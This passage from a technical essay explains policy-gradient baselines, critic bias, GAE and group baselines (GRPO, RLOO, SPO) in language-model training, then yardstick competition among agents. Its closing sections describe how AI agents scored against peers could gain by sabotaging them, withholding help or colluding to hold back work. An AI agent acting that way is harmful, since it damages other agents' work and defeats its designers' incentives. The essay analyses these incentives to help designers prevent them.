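The current state was settled before the action, so its error adds zero on average, by the proof above. The next state depends on the action, so its error remains. The bias in the gradient is

δ × average of e(next state) × ∇log π(a)

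Suppose δ = 1 and each action in the two-action example leads to its own next state, where the agent later receives the reward of 1 or 0.

| Critic's estimate after the good action | After the bad action | Critic's mean squared error | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.05 |

A low critic loss is weak evidence that the gradient is right. The critic with by far the largest error gives the right gradient, because it is wrong by the same amount after both actions. The last critic is much closer to the true values but ranks the two states in the wrong order.

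If bootstrapping biases the critic, its estimates may rise during training while measured returns do not. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples reduce noise, but even with unlimited data, a biased algorithm may fail to converge or may settle on a policy that small changes could improve.

### Generalized advantage estimation

An algorithm can reduce this bias by using more real rewards before it turns to the critic. With k rewards, the bias comes from the critic's error k steps later, multiplied by δᵏ. But the estimate then also includes the luck of k steps. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues propose, averages the estimates for all values of k. The estimate that uses k rewards gets a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference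 errors:

error now + δλ × (next error) + (δλ)² × (the one after) + …

The three-step episode used earlier to show that predictions cancel had errors of 1, −1 and 2, with δ = 1, so the weight on its first action is 1 − λ + 2λ². This weight is 1 at λ = 0, the one-step estimate, and 1.86 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 it is 2, which is the full return of 8 minus the first prediction of 6.

At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. For smaller λ, the critic's error l steps ahead has a weight of (1 − λ)λˡ⁻¹δˡ. With λ = 0.95 and δ = 1, an error that affects only the next state contributes 5% of its size. A lasting error contributes more. If an action leads to a part of the task where the critic is too optimistic by one unit in each of the next 20 states, the weights on those errors add up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, so almost two thirds of the one-unit error remains.

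Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is the same as adding potential-based reward shaping, with the critic as the potential, and then discounting by δλ instead of δ. When λ is below 1, this discount differs from the δ used in the shaping, so the critic's later predictions do not fully cancel.

In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, intermediate values of λ usually worked best. Over 21 runs of the CartPole task, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, as did λ between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results. A designer can run the same comparison. If λ = 1 leads to different behavior and not just slower learning, the critic's errors are probably affecting the policy.

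The discount factor can also bias the gradient, even with a perfect critic. Schulman and colleagues treat the total undiscounted reward as the real goal and use discounting only to reduce noise, but discounting also gives delayed effects less weight. If an action brings a reward of −1 now and +2 after 300 steps, its true advantage is +1, but at δ = 0.99 the later reward counts for only 0.10 and the advantage appears to be −0.90. An agent trained this way will neglect work that is rewarded late.

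### Fitting the critic on the samples it scores

A critic that takes only the state as input can still depend on the action if the designer trains it on a batch of results before using it to score that batch. Each action's result then affects that action's own baseline.

Suppose training moves the critic's prediction for each task a fraction f of the way to the observed reward. The difference between reward and baseline shrinks to 1 − f of its original size, and so does the gradient. With f = 0.9, the expected gradient in the two-action example falls from 0.25 to 0.025. In the extreme case Schulman and colleagues describe, the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every temporal-difference error is zero and the estimated gradient is zero too.

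A large network can memorize the result of a one-time task more easily than the many different results of a common task, so rare tasks lose more of their influence on training. A larger step size would make up for the loss only if every task lost the same proportion of its influence.

Schulman and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the weights with the old critic, updating the policy, and only then fitting the critic to the new data. A reviewer can look for the problem by comparing the critic's error on the batch it is about to score with its error on fresh attempts. A much lower error on the batch suggests that the critic has already learned from those results.

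### Old samples and old critics

The proof also assumes that the samples come from the policy the algorithm is updating. Training systems often reuse data from an earlier version. Suppose the current policy chooses the good action half of the time, but the samples date from when it did so only 20% of the time. The average update is then

0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − b) + 0.8 × 0.5 × b = 0.1 + 0.3b

The baseline now changes the expected gradient, which is 0.1 at b = 0, 0.4 at b = 1 and −0.2 at b = −1. To test for this dependence, the reviewer can add the same constant to every baseline and recalculate the average gradient on the same large sample. If the average changes by more than sampling noise would produce, the samples do not match the policy.

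Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying each update by the action's current probability divided by its old one. Here these weights are 2.5 and 0.625, and the average is again 0.25 for every b. The correction gets noisy when the old policy rarely took an action that the current one favors, because a few samples then get very large weights.

An outdated critic is less of a problem when the samples are fresh. Used only as a baseline, it adds noise but no bias, because its value is still fixed before the action is sampled. If the algorithm bootstraps from it, the critic estimates what the old policy would have earned from the next state. When the new policy improves on the old one much more from some states than from others, the error in these estimates depends on the action.

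### When an inaccurate critic gives the exact gradient

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed how an algorithm can use an approximate value function to estimate the gradient. In their method, the critic estimates the value of each action, and that estimate replaces the measured return. This is different from subtracting it. The estimate causes no bias if it meets the compatible-function condition, which has two parts:

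- The critic's slope with respect to its own parameters w equals ∇log π(a). A critic of the form w · ∇log π(a) satisfies this.
- The parameters w minimize the critic's mean squared error on actions drawn from the current policy.

At the least-squares solution, the critic's remaining error is uncorrelated with each of its input features. The features here are the components of ∇log π(a), so the bias in the gradient, which is the average of (true value − estimate) × ∇log π(a), is zero.

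In the two-action example, the feature is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one, and the best fit is w = 1. The critic therefore values the actions at 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. Both values are wrong, yet they give the correct expected gradient, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Sutton and colleagues used this result to prove that a form of policy iteration converges to a locally optimal policy for any differentiable approximation of the policy. The condition is restrictive in practice because the critic needs one feature for every policy parameter, and the designer has to refit the critic whenever the policy changes. A separate neural network trained to predict returns does not generally satisfy the condition.

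### Gains that came from something else

Between 2017 and 2018, several research groups reported that action-dependent baselines, with the correction included, made training much more efficient without adding bias. To examine why, Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it chooses, and the randomness that follows the action. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second part, and an ordinary baseline already removes much of that.

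They measured each part of the variance on simulated control tasks, including Humanoid, where the agent controls a human-shaped robot. When the algorithm used full returns, chance events after the action added so much variance that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. With GAE, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the variance. But learned baselines gave about the same variance whether or not they took the action as an input, and far more than a perfect baseline would have given.

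This left the reported gains unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the published code. They found a different cause in each case:

- The code for a method called Q-Prop divided the main term of the gradient by the standard deviation of the batch, but did not divide the correction term. The two no longer added up to the true gradient.
- Liu and colleagues had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. Their comparison used a poorly trained value function, and adding an ordinary baseline gave a similar reduction.
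- The same code also fitted the baseline to each batch before scoring it.
- The continuous-control code for a third method, LAX, had two serious errors. With these corrected, it did no better than an ordinary baseline.

In the two-action example, predictions of 0.8 and 0 leave remaining rewards of 0.2 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing only the main term by this gives 0.05/0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.25. With a single parameter, this changes only the step size, but with many parameters it can also change the direction. On a task where the standard deviation is 100, the measured results would get a hundredth of their proper weight relative to the critic's predictions.

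Tucker and colleagues then ran Q-Prop with both terms divided. On Humanoid and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this unbiased version did about as well as trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm without an action-dependent baseline. The original, biased version beat both, so its improvement over TRPO came from the bias, which reduced noise. But the bias does not reliably help. The version that fitted its baseline to the current batch did best on Humanoid but became unstable on HalfCheetah.

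A simpler change, accounting for the time left in an episode, improved results more. Standard value functions leave this out, although an agent with ten steps left can earn less than one with a thousand. Tucker and colleagues had the critic predict an average reward per step, multiplied it by the discounted time remaining, and added an adjustment for the state. Over five runs per task, this beat TRPO with its usual value function and with either kind of added baseline. Because the time remaining is known before the agent acts, using it in a baseline adds no bias. A designer with a noisy baseline should look for missing inputs like this one before considering any that depend on the action.

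### Baselines also change where training ends up

An unbiased baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but the agent learns from one particular sequence of samples, and its early updates affect which actions it samples later. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that two baselines can give gradient estimates with equal variance and still lead to different final policies.

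They mainly study the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In their setting, it divides the sampled action's update by that action's probability. One experiment uses rewards of 1 and 0, as in the example above, with a baseline of −1. The average update still favors the good action by the same amount at every point in training. But the bad action's reward of 0 is also above the baseline, so each time the agent tries that action, it becomes more likely to try it again. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended up on the bad action, in order of increasing step size.

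In a second experiment, the agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a probability below 1% for the best action. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline with the lowest variance, then shifted it up or down by 0.5, which gives the same variance in either direction. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7, while all runs with the higher one reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the wrong action, because it can fall below 0.7, and the second-best action then gains probability whenever the agent samples it.

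A baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. The best action's reward is above the baseline, so sampling that action raises its probability. The other two rewards are below the baseline, so sampling either of those actions lowers its probability and shifts some of it to the best action. Every sample therefore makes the best action more likely, and Chung and colleagues prove that training always converges to it with such a baseline.

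A similar pattern appeared on a grid of four rooms, with a large reward in the farthest room and smaller ones on the way. On average over 50 runs, low baselines made the policy settle early and earn less. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agent got stuck without reaching any rewards. High baselines kept the agent exploring and earned more, but the policy did not fully settle on the best route.

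Mei and colleagues (2023) explain how the value function prevents such failures in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, an action becomes more likely every time it is sampled. If the agent keeps choosing the same action, the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially. If that probability starts at 1/2 and halves each time, the chance that the agent never tries another action is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%.

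With the value function as the baseline, the updates slow down as the policy settles. When the agent almost always takes one action, the average reward is close to that action's reward, so their difference is close to zero. The probability of trying another action then shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. If that probability is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of never trying another action in t steps is 1/(t + 1). This approaches zero as t grows, so the agent eventually samples the better action and can learn from it.

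Mei and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability one. The variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain this result. Convergence can be slow. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the agent started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95 compared with 0.97 for the best. It needed about 8 million updates to leave that action.

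The proof uses the true value of the current policy, and Mei and colleagues leave learned baselines as an open question. This matters when the baseline predictor lags behind the agent. In the running example, a baseline stuck far too low does not change which output is best. But experiments by Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent trained by policy gradients might not find that output. If nearly every result beats the baseline, training reinforces whatever the agent tried first.

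Chung and colleagues show that the designer can also remove the risk by changing how the agent samples. If every action keeps a minimum probability during data collection, and importance sampling corrects the updates, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action for any bounded baseline in problems where the agent makes a single decision. The minimum can shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

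## Baselines from groups of samples in language-model training

A critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, and Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call its training notoriously unstable. Many developers therefore train without one. They sample several answers to the same prompt, score each one, and use the group's scores as the baseline. Calculations below without a named source are original.

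### Two formulas

Suppose the model gives G answers to a prompt, and answer i has score rᵢ. The advantage of an answer is the weight that training puts on it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculate it as follows:

- RLOO: rᵢ − (average score of the other G − 1 answers)
- GRPO: (rᵢ − average score of all G answers) / (standard deviation of all G scores)

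The table shows the advantages when three of eight answers are right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 2/7 = 0.714 | 0 − 3/7 = −0.429 |
| Group mean, no division | 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 | 0 − 3/8 = −0.375 |
| GRPO | 0.625/0.484 = 1.29 | −0.375/0.484 = −0.77 |

The RLOO baseline causes no bias, because the model samples the other answers independently of the one it judges. The group mean does contain the answer's own score, with a weight of 1/G, so

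rᵢ − group mean = (1 − 1/G) × (rᵢ − average of the others)

With eight answers per prompt, every advantage is 0.875 times its RLOO value, so the expected gradient is scaled by the same factor and keeps its direction. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves this result, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* notes that the learning rate absorbs the factor in practice. The learning rate can do this only if all groups have the same size. If slow answers time out and one prompt keeps only two of its eight, its factor drops to 0.5 and it loses influence relative to the other prompts.

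The formulas also assume that an answer's score does not depend on the rest of the group. A bonus for answers that differ from the others, for example, breaks this assumption because each answer then affects the scores in its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO's update can then differ from the true gradient. The paper proposes recalculating the other answers' scores without the judged answer and using those scores in the baseline. The designer can then add a term for the answer's effect on the other scores, or omit it and treat the rest of the group as fixed when crediting each answer.

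### What the standard deviation changes

Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. The average of ∇log π is ∇p/p over right answers and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones. Both are multiples of ∇p, the direction that changes the success rate fastest. So if the samples are drawn from the current model, any rule that turns right-or-wrong scores into advantages gives an average update of ∇p times a number, set by the rule, that determines how much each prompt counts.

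GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for a large group is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt. A prompt that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO multiplies its update by 2.0. For a prompt solved one time in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the multiplier is about 3.0. In groups of eight, chance variation lowers these multipliers to 1.86 and 2.26, averaged over all possible groups.

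The model is then no longer trained to maximize its average success rate. In large groups, GRPO's average update is the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this quantity by 0.20, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 0.28, although both add the same number of correct answers.

A designer may want extra weight on hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 prompts with groups of eight samples. Prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient, compared with 14.3% without the division, and the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, whereas in a real model learning one prompt can help or harm performance on another.

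Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies lucky successes. In a group of 16, a lone right answer has an advantage of 3.87, while a right answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lone right answer does not always come from sound reasoning. If it was a guess on a multiple-choice question, GRPO would strongly reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

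*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that when a learned reward model gives numeric scores, a single outlier can distort the whole group. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third is above the mean of 2.5, so training raises its probability. If the reward model mistakenly gives the last answer 50, the mean becomes 14 and GRPO's advantages are −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. Training now lowers the third answer's probability and penalizes the first three answers almost equally.

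### Groups with identical scores

If all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, each score equals the mean. Every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the model. With independent answers, the chance of this is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer is independently right with probability p, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same right-or-wrong score is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run in which 69.25% of 800 logged groups had identical scores. All answers were wrong in 54.75% of the 800 groups and right in 14.50%. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of groups with identical scores rose from roughly 60% to over 80%.

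Groups whose answers all succeed or all fail waste computation, but they do not bias the RLOO gradient estimate, because its expected value already includes them. One workaround is to keep sampling answers to a prompt until there is at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate that, for a success probability p, this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, or about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01.

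### The length of an answer

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes wrong answers longer. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.5, one with 100 tokens gets −0.005 per token and one with 1,000 tokens gets −0.0005. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, and a short right answer is rewarded more per token than a long one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds the same bias. Because answers with the same score can differ in length, the division can change the direction of a prompt's update as well as its size.

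Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is RLOO's multiplied by 1 − 1/G. They also checked five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's formula does not include that division.

To test the change, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems, with similar accuracy. This suggests that GRPO's formula caused part of the growth in length, which developers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not separately measure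 the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

### A dispute over bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since the others do not change the model. Suppose each answer has a probability p of 1/8 of being right, and a group has eight answers. About a third of groups contain no right answer. In the mixed groups, the mean score averages 0.19 instead of 0.125, so the baseline is too high. On easy prompts it is too low. They conclude that the model learns too little from right answers to hard prompts and from wrong answers to easy ones.

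The title of Yang and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorem. They state that the baseline is unbiased when all groups are counted, which agrees with the proofs for RLOO. Most of the shortfall on hard prompts also has a simpler cause, which is that the baseline includes the answer's own score. In the example, a right answer has an average advantage of 0.766 in mixed groups, when the correct value is 0.875. The ratio of the two is also 0.875, which is the usual effect of including the answer's own score, and this effect disappears under RLOO. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise considers it fairly harmless because it only rescales the advantages.

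Under RLOO, wrong answers in mixed groups get too large a penalty, averaging −0.21 instead of −0.125. But wrong answers get no penalty in groups where every answer is wrong, which brings the average over all groups to exactly −0.125.

Discarding groups can still change how much each prompt counts. If the system replaces a discarded group with a new random prompt, the relative weights stay the same. If it samples new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, it multiplies the prompt's weight by 1 divided by the chance of a mixed group. This factor is 1.52 at p = 1/8 and 1.01 at p = 1/2.

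Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's recent accuracy over all prompts. It gives right answers more weight and wrong answers less on prompts that look harder than average, and does the reverse on easier prompts. Average mathematics scores rose for all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, for example from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. These gains do not show that bias was the problem, because the correction also changes how much each prompt counts, and that alone could have helped.

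A less disputed bias arises when the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Importance sampling corrects for the difference, but developers often limit the correction for each token to reduce noise. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that using the group mean as a baseline generally introduces bias when the correction is limited. To remove this bias, the paper applies the limited correction to each update direction, then subtracts the average of the corrected directions over all the tokens that the model could have generated at that point.

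### A running success rate for each prompt

Xu and Ding's method, single-stream policy optimization (SPO), needs only one new answer per prompt. It keeps a running count of successes, s, and failures, f, and uses s/(s + f) as the baseline for the next answer. After each answer with score r, it updates the counts:

s ← ρs + r, and f ← ρf + (1 − r)

The factor ρ reduces the weight of old results. SPO sets it between 0.875 and 0.96, with a lower value if the model has changed more since it last answered the prompt. In the long run, the baseline is a running average with an update rate of 1 − ρ, or 0.125 to 0.04, and an effective window of about 8 to 25 answers.

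A wrong answer therefore lowers the prompt's later baselines, but SPO's updates give the model no credit for that, so training does not teach it to fail on purpose.

The baseline causes no bias because SPO takes its value before sampling the answer and updates it afterwards. Updating the baseline before using it would have the same effect as fitting a critic to a batch and then scoring that batch with it. The advantage would be multiplied by ρ, which would shrink it to 87.5% of its proper size at ρ = 0.875 and to 96% at ρ = 0.96.

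### When the running estimate lags

The estimate falls behind when the model improves faster than new answers to that prompt arrive. This is most likely for rarely sampled prompts, because the model can improve on them between visits by learning from other prompts. Suppose a prompt's success rate rises by 0.02 from one visit to the next. At ρ = 0.875, the results in the baseline are 8 visits old on average, so the baseline is 0.16 too low.

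A lag adds noise to the gradient. If the length of the update direction is unrelated to the score, this noise depends mainly on the mean squared advantage, which for a fixed baseline b is

p(1 − p) + (b − p)²

The table gives this quantity at p = 0.5. It includes the random error of estimated baselines.

| Baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.250 |
| Running estimate, no lag | 0.267 |
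| Average of seven other answers | 0.286 |
| Running estimate, 0.16 too low | 0.292 |
| Running estimate, 0.4 too low | 0.427 |
| No baseline | 0.500 |

The running estimate is less noisy than the average of seven other answers when its lag is below about 0.14. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the extra variance from a group baseline, compared with a method that knows the true success rate, falls in proportion to 1/G², where G is the group size.

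*Shrinking the Variance* proposes combining the prompt's average reward with the average over the whole batch when there are very few answers per prompt. The batch average gets more weight when the prompt's average is noisier. The method stays unbiased because the baseline is kept independent of the answer it is applied to.

Using even the exact success rate, p, as the baseline can make updates noisier than using no baseline. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, where this happens whenever p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9, the baseline makes the variance 64 times as high, because it changes the update from 0.1 to 0.01 after a right answer and from 0 to 0.81 after a wrong one. This pattern need not hold for a model that can give many different answers.

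### Evidence for running estimates

Xu and Ding trained a model with 8 billion parameters using SPO and GRPO separately, and compared the results on five mathematics competitions. When the most common answer from 32 attempts was taken as the final answer, SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The average accuracy of single attempts was almost the same, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO.

In smaller tests, performance fell sharply without the running estimate. When SPO did not start from eight earlier answers per prompt, training was unstable at first and ended with lower performance. SPO also beat a method whose baseline was calculated only once, before training, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

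SPO samples a prompt more often when its estimated success rate v is near one half, in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05. With accurate estimates, a prompt solved one time in eight therefore gets about 0.7 times as many samples as one solved half the time. GRPO's division instead shifts weight toward prompts with success rates far from one half, so comparing the two methods tests more than their baselines.

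Because SPO doesn't have to wait for a whole group, it can also save time when some answers take much longer than others. In a simulation, Xu and Ding started 48 attempts under each method and stopped once they had a batch of 24. SPO took 112 seconds and the group method took 486. But Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SPO++* that taking whichever attempts finish first can favor short ones.

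SPO++ adapts the method to systems where answers return out of order. It fixes each answer's baseline when it sends the request. If it read the baseline when the answer came back, a long answer would get a more recent baseline than a short one, so the baseline would depend on the answer. SPO++ also discounts each past result by the number of model versions since the one that produced it, rather than by when it arrived. At ρ = 0.875, a result from ten versions ago has a weight of 0.26.

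SPO++ learned faster than SPO on average in all three settings that Ruan and colleagues tested, but they changed several things at once. The only change they tested separately was centering the advantages over tokens instead of answers. If an answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and one of 300 tokens has −0.5, the average over answers is zero, but the average over tokens is −0.25. Centering over tokens raised their measure of early learning by 10.7 percentage points over three runs. They also allowed only one open request per prompt, so they did not test what happens when answers to the same prompt return out of order.

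## Comparing the agent with others

The group baselines in the last section compare several answers to one prompt within a training step. A designer can also build a comparison into the reward itself by scoring each agent against the results of comparable agents instead of its own past results. Economists call this yardstick competition. Under this scheme, an agent's good results no longer raise its own later baseline, but the agents can gain by holding back together or by harming each other. Calculations below without a named source are original.

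### Firms that set each other's prices

Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition in 1985 for local monopolies, such as water companies that each serve a different region. A regulator wants low costs and low prices but doesn't know how far each firm could cut its costs. If the regulator sets each firm's price equal to that firm's own cost, a firm that saves money has to lower its price by the same amount and gains nothing. A fixed price lets the firm keep what it saves, but the regulator has to guess the right price.

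Under Shleifer's rule, each firm's price is the average unit cost of the other firms. Each firm also receives a payment equal to the average amount the others spent on reducing costs. A firm cannot change its own price or payment, so it keeps everything it saves and cuts costs as long as the saving exceeds the expense.

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, use a version with two firms and no payment. Instead of spending money to reduce costs, each firm enjoys a private benefit from letting them rise, worth 40c − c² at a unit cost of c. Customers buy 34 − p/2 units at price p. Cutting c by one unit therefore saves 34 − p/2 and gives up about 40 − 2c of the private benefit. The firm does best where the two are equal. Since p is the other firm's cost, this gives

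own cost = 3 + (other firm's cost)/4

If one firm has a cost of 20, the other does best with a cost of 8. The first then does best with 5, the second with 4.25, and so on toward 4, the only cost at which neither firm wants to change. This cost is also efficient, because customers pay what the product costs and the firm would give up more to reduce the cost further than the reduction would be worth. The regulator doesn't need to know either formula to reach this result.

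The argument assumes the firms are comparable. If one serves a region where any firm would have high costs, it may lose money however well its managers run it. The regulator also has to keep to its rule. If it lets a firm charge more because its costs stay high, that firm's costs affect its own price again.

### Five agents

Suppose five agents work on the running example, and each agent's baseline is the mean outcome of the other four in the same period. An extra unit of outcome raises an agent's reward by one unit and leaves its baseline unchanged, now and later. The marginal reward is therefore 1 at every discount factor δ, and each agent produces 1. An agent judged against a running average of its own results produces only 0.18 at α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

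If the designer uses the mean outcome of all five agents as the baseline, a fifth of the agent's own outcome is subtracted from its reward, so its marginal reward and output fall to 0.8. The effect is larger in smaller groups. In the model of Potters and colleagues, costs settle at 13.1 instead of 4 if the price is the average of both firms' costs.

Comparison can also make the reward less noisy. Suppose each agent's outcome contains common noise with variance 4, for example from a server that all the agents use, and individual noise with variance 1, so the raw outcome has variance 5. Subtracting the mean outcome of the four other agents cancels the common noise but adds the average of their individual noise, which has variance 1/4, so the reward has variance 1.25.

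### When other agents' results are worth using

Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concludes that competition between agents "has merit solely as a device to extract information optimally". In the example, other agents' results give information only about the common noise. Without that noise, comparing the agent with them would raise the variance of the reward from 1 to 1.25.

The designer can also subtract only a fraction w of the others' mean and take the rest of the baseline from a number fixed in advance. With five agents, the variance is

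(1 − w)² × (common variance) + (1 + w²/4) × (individual variance)

The best w is the common variance divided by the sum of the common variance and a quarter of the individual variance. This is 0.94 in the example. If the common variance were 0.25, the best w would be 0.5. An agent that takes the others' behavior as given has a marginal reward of 1 at any w.

Holmström's point is about how accurately a designer can judge one result. When the baseline is retrained, other agents' results also provide outside evidence of how hard the task is, so the baseline doesn't have to rely as much on the agent's own past.

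### Targets at an employment agency

*Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction with the targets of 354 units of a government agency that helps long-term unemployed people find work. According to *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2018), the agency sorted the units into 12 groups with similar local economies. It judged the units mainly by how much they reduced welfare payments.

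In some groups, the units' results rose and fell together, so one unit's results were good evidence of conditions at the others. Casas-Arce and colleagues found that targets in these groups depended more on the peers' past results and less on the unit's own, and that managers had less incentive to withhold effort at the end of the year. In poorly matched groups, managers who met their targets early tended to slack off in the fourth quarter, when further good results would mainly have raised the next target.

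This fits the theory, but the well-matched units may also have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned them to groups at random.

The agency's experience also shows a limit of using peers' past results, which is that they don't reflect shocks that come later. The agency set tougher targets for 2008 after a strong 2007, but by 2009, in the recession, units were spending more than expected. The agency then eased the targets for 2010. Comparing units with their peers' results from the same period takes in the effect of such a shock.

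### Agents with different tasks

A fixed difference in difficulty does not change the marginal reward, but it gives agents with easier tasks an undeserved advantage. If two different agents had produced the two results in the coding example from the first section, a raw comparison would put the agent with the easy task 8 tests ahead. Subtracting the predictions first would put the agent with the hard task 5 tests ahead.

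The designer should make this adjustment only for differences that the agents did not choose, and should estimate it without the results of the agent being adjusted for. Suppose only one of the five agents works on databases. If the designer estimates the difficulty of database tasks from that agent's results, poor work by the agent will make the tasks look harder and lower its later baselines, so the ratchet effect returns. If no other agent has done similar work, the designer needs another way to measure difficulty.

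### Harming peers and refusing to help

With four peers, an agent gains 0.25 for each unit by which it lowers one peer's result. If it slows down a server that all four use and lowers each peer's result by one unit, it gains one unit, as much as it would by raising its own result by one unit. A larger comparison group reduces the gain from harming a single peer, but not the gain from harming all of them at once.

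The agent also has a reason not to help its peers. If it shares a tool that raises one peer's result by one unit, its reward falls by 0.25. If the tool raises every agent's result by one unit, including its own, its reward doesn't change.

Executives have strong incentives of this kind. Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations* reports that the share of companies that compare their top managers with peers has risen from about 20% to 65% since 2006. When the contract includes such a comparison, the average chief executive can earn roughly $7 million by outperforming peers.

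*Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans) found that firms that judge their chief executives on relative stock performance routinely disclose information that lowers their peers' stock prices. The disclosures seemed to target the peers whose losses would help the executive most. The peers' prices did not recover afterwards, which suggests the information was accurate. A designer who checked agents' statements only for accuracy would miss this kind of sabotage.

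*Relative Target Setting and Cooperation* points out that most research covers executives of large public companies, who have little opportunity to cooperate with their peers. Managers at lower levels often need to cooperate, so comparing them can harm a company more. The same is true of AI agents that share code or tools.

The designer can reduce sabotage by giving each agent its own files and a fixed share of computing time, or by comparing it with agents whose work it cannot reach. The designer can encourage help by measuring how it affects the other agents and rewarding it separately.

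### Collusion

The five agents' rewards always add up to zero, because each outcome raises one agent's reward by 1 and lowers the other four agents' rewards by 0.25 each. As a group, the agents therefore gain nothing from their output but still bear its cost. Each nets −0.5 on average if all produce 1, and 0 if all produce nothing.

An agent that breaks such an arrangement by producing 1 while the others produce nothing nets 0.5 that period. But if the others respond by producing 1 from then on, the agent loses 0.5 in every later period compared with colluding. Collusion can therefore last if δ is at least 0.5.

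The designer can remove this gain by adding the average cost of the other four agents to each agent's reward, as in Shleifer's scheme. Every agent then nets zero whenever all five choose the same output, but each still does best at a = 1 given what the others do. The designer has to measure the cost, which may be possible for computing time but not for a manager's effort. In Potters and colleagues' version, the regulator does not pay firms for the private benefit they give up, so the firms gain by colluding. Each earns 400 if both keep their costs at 20, compared with 144 at the efficient level.

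They tested two pricing rules on 29 pairs of students, who each played 50 rounds with the same partner.

| | Price is the other firm's cost | Price is the average of both costs |
|---|---|---|
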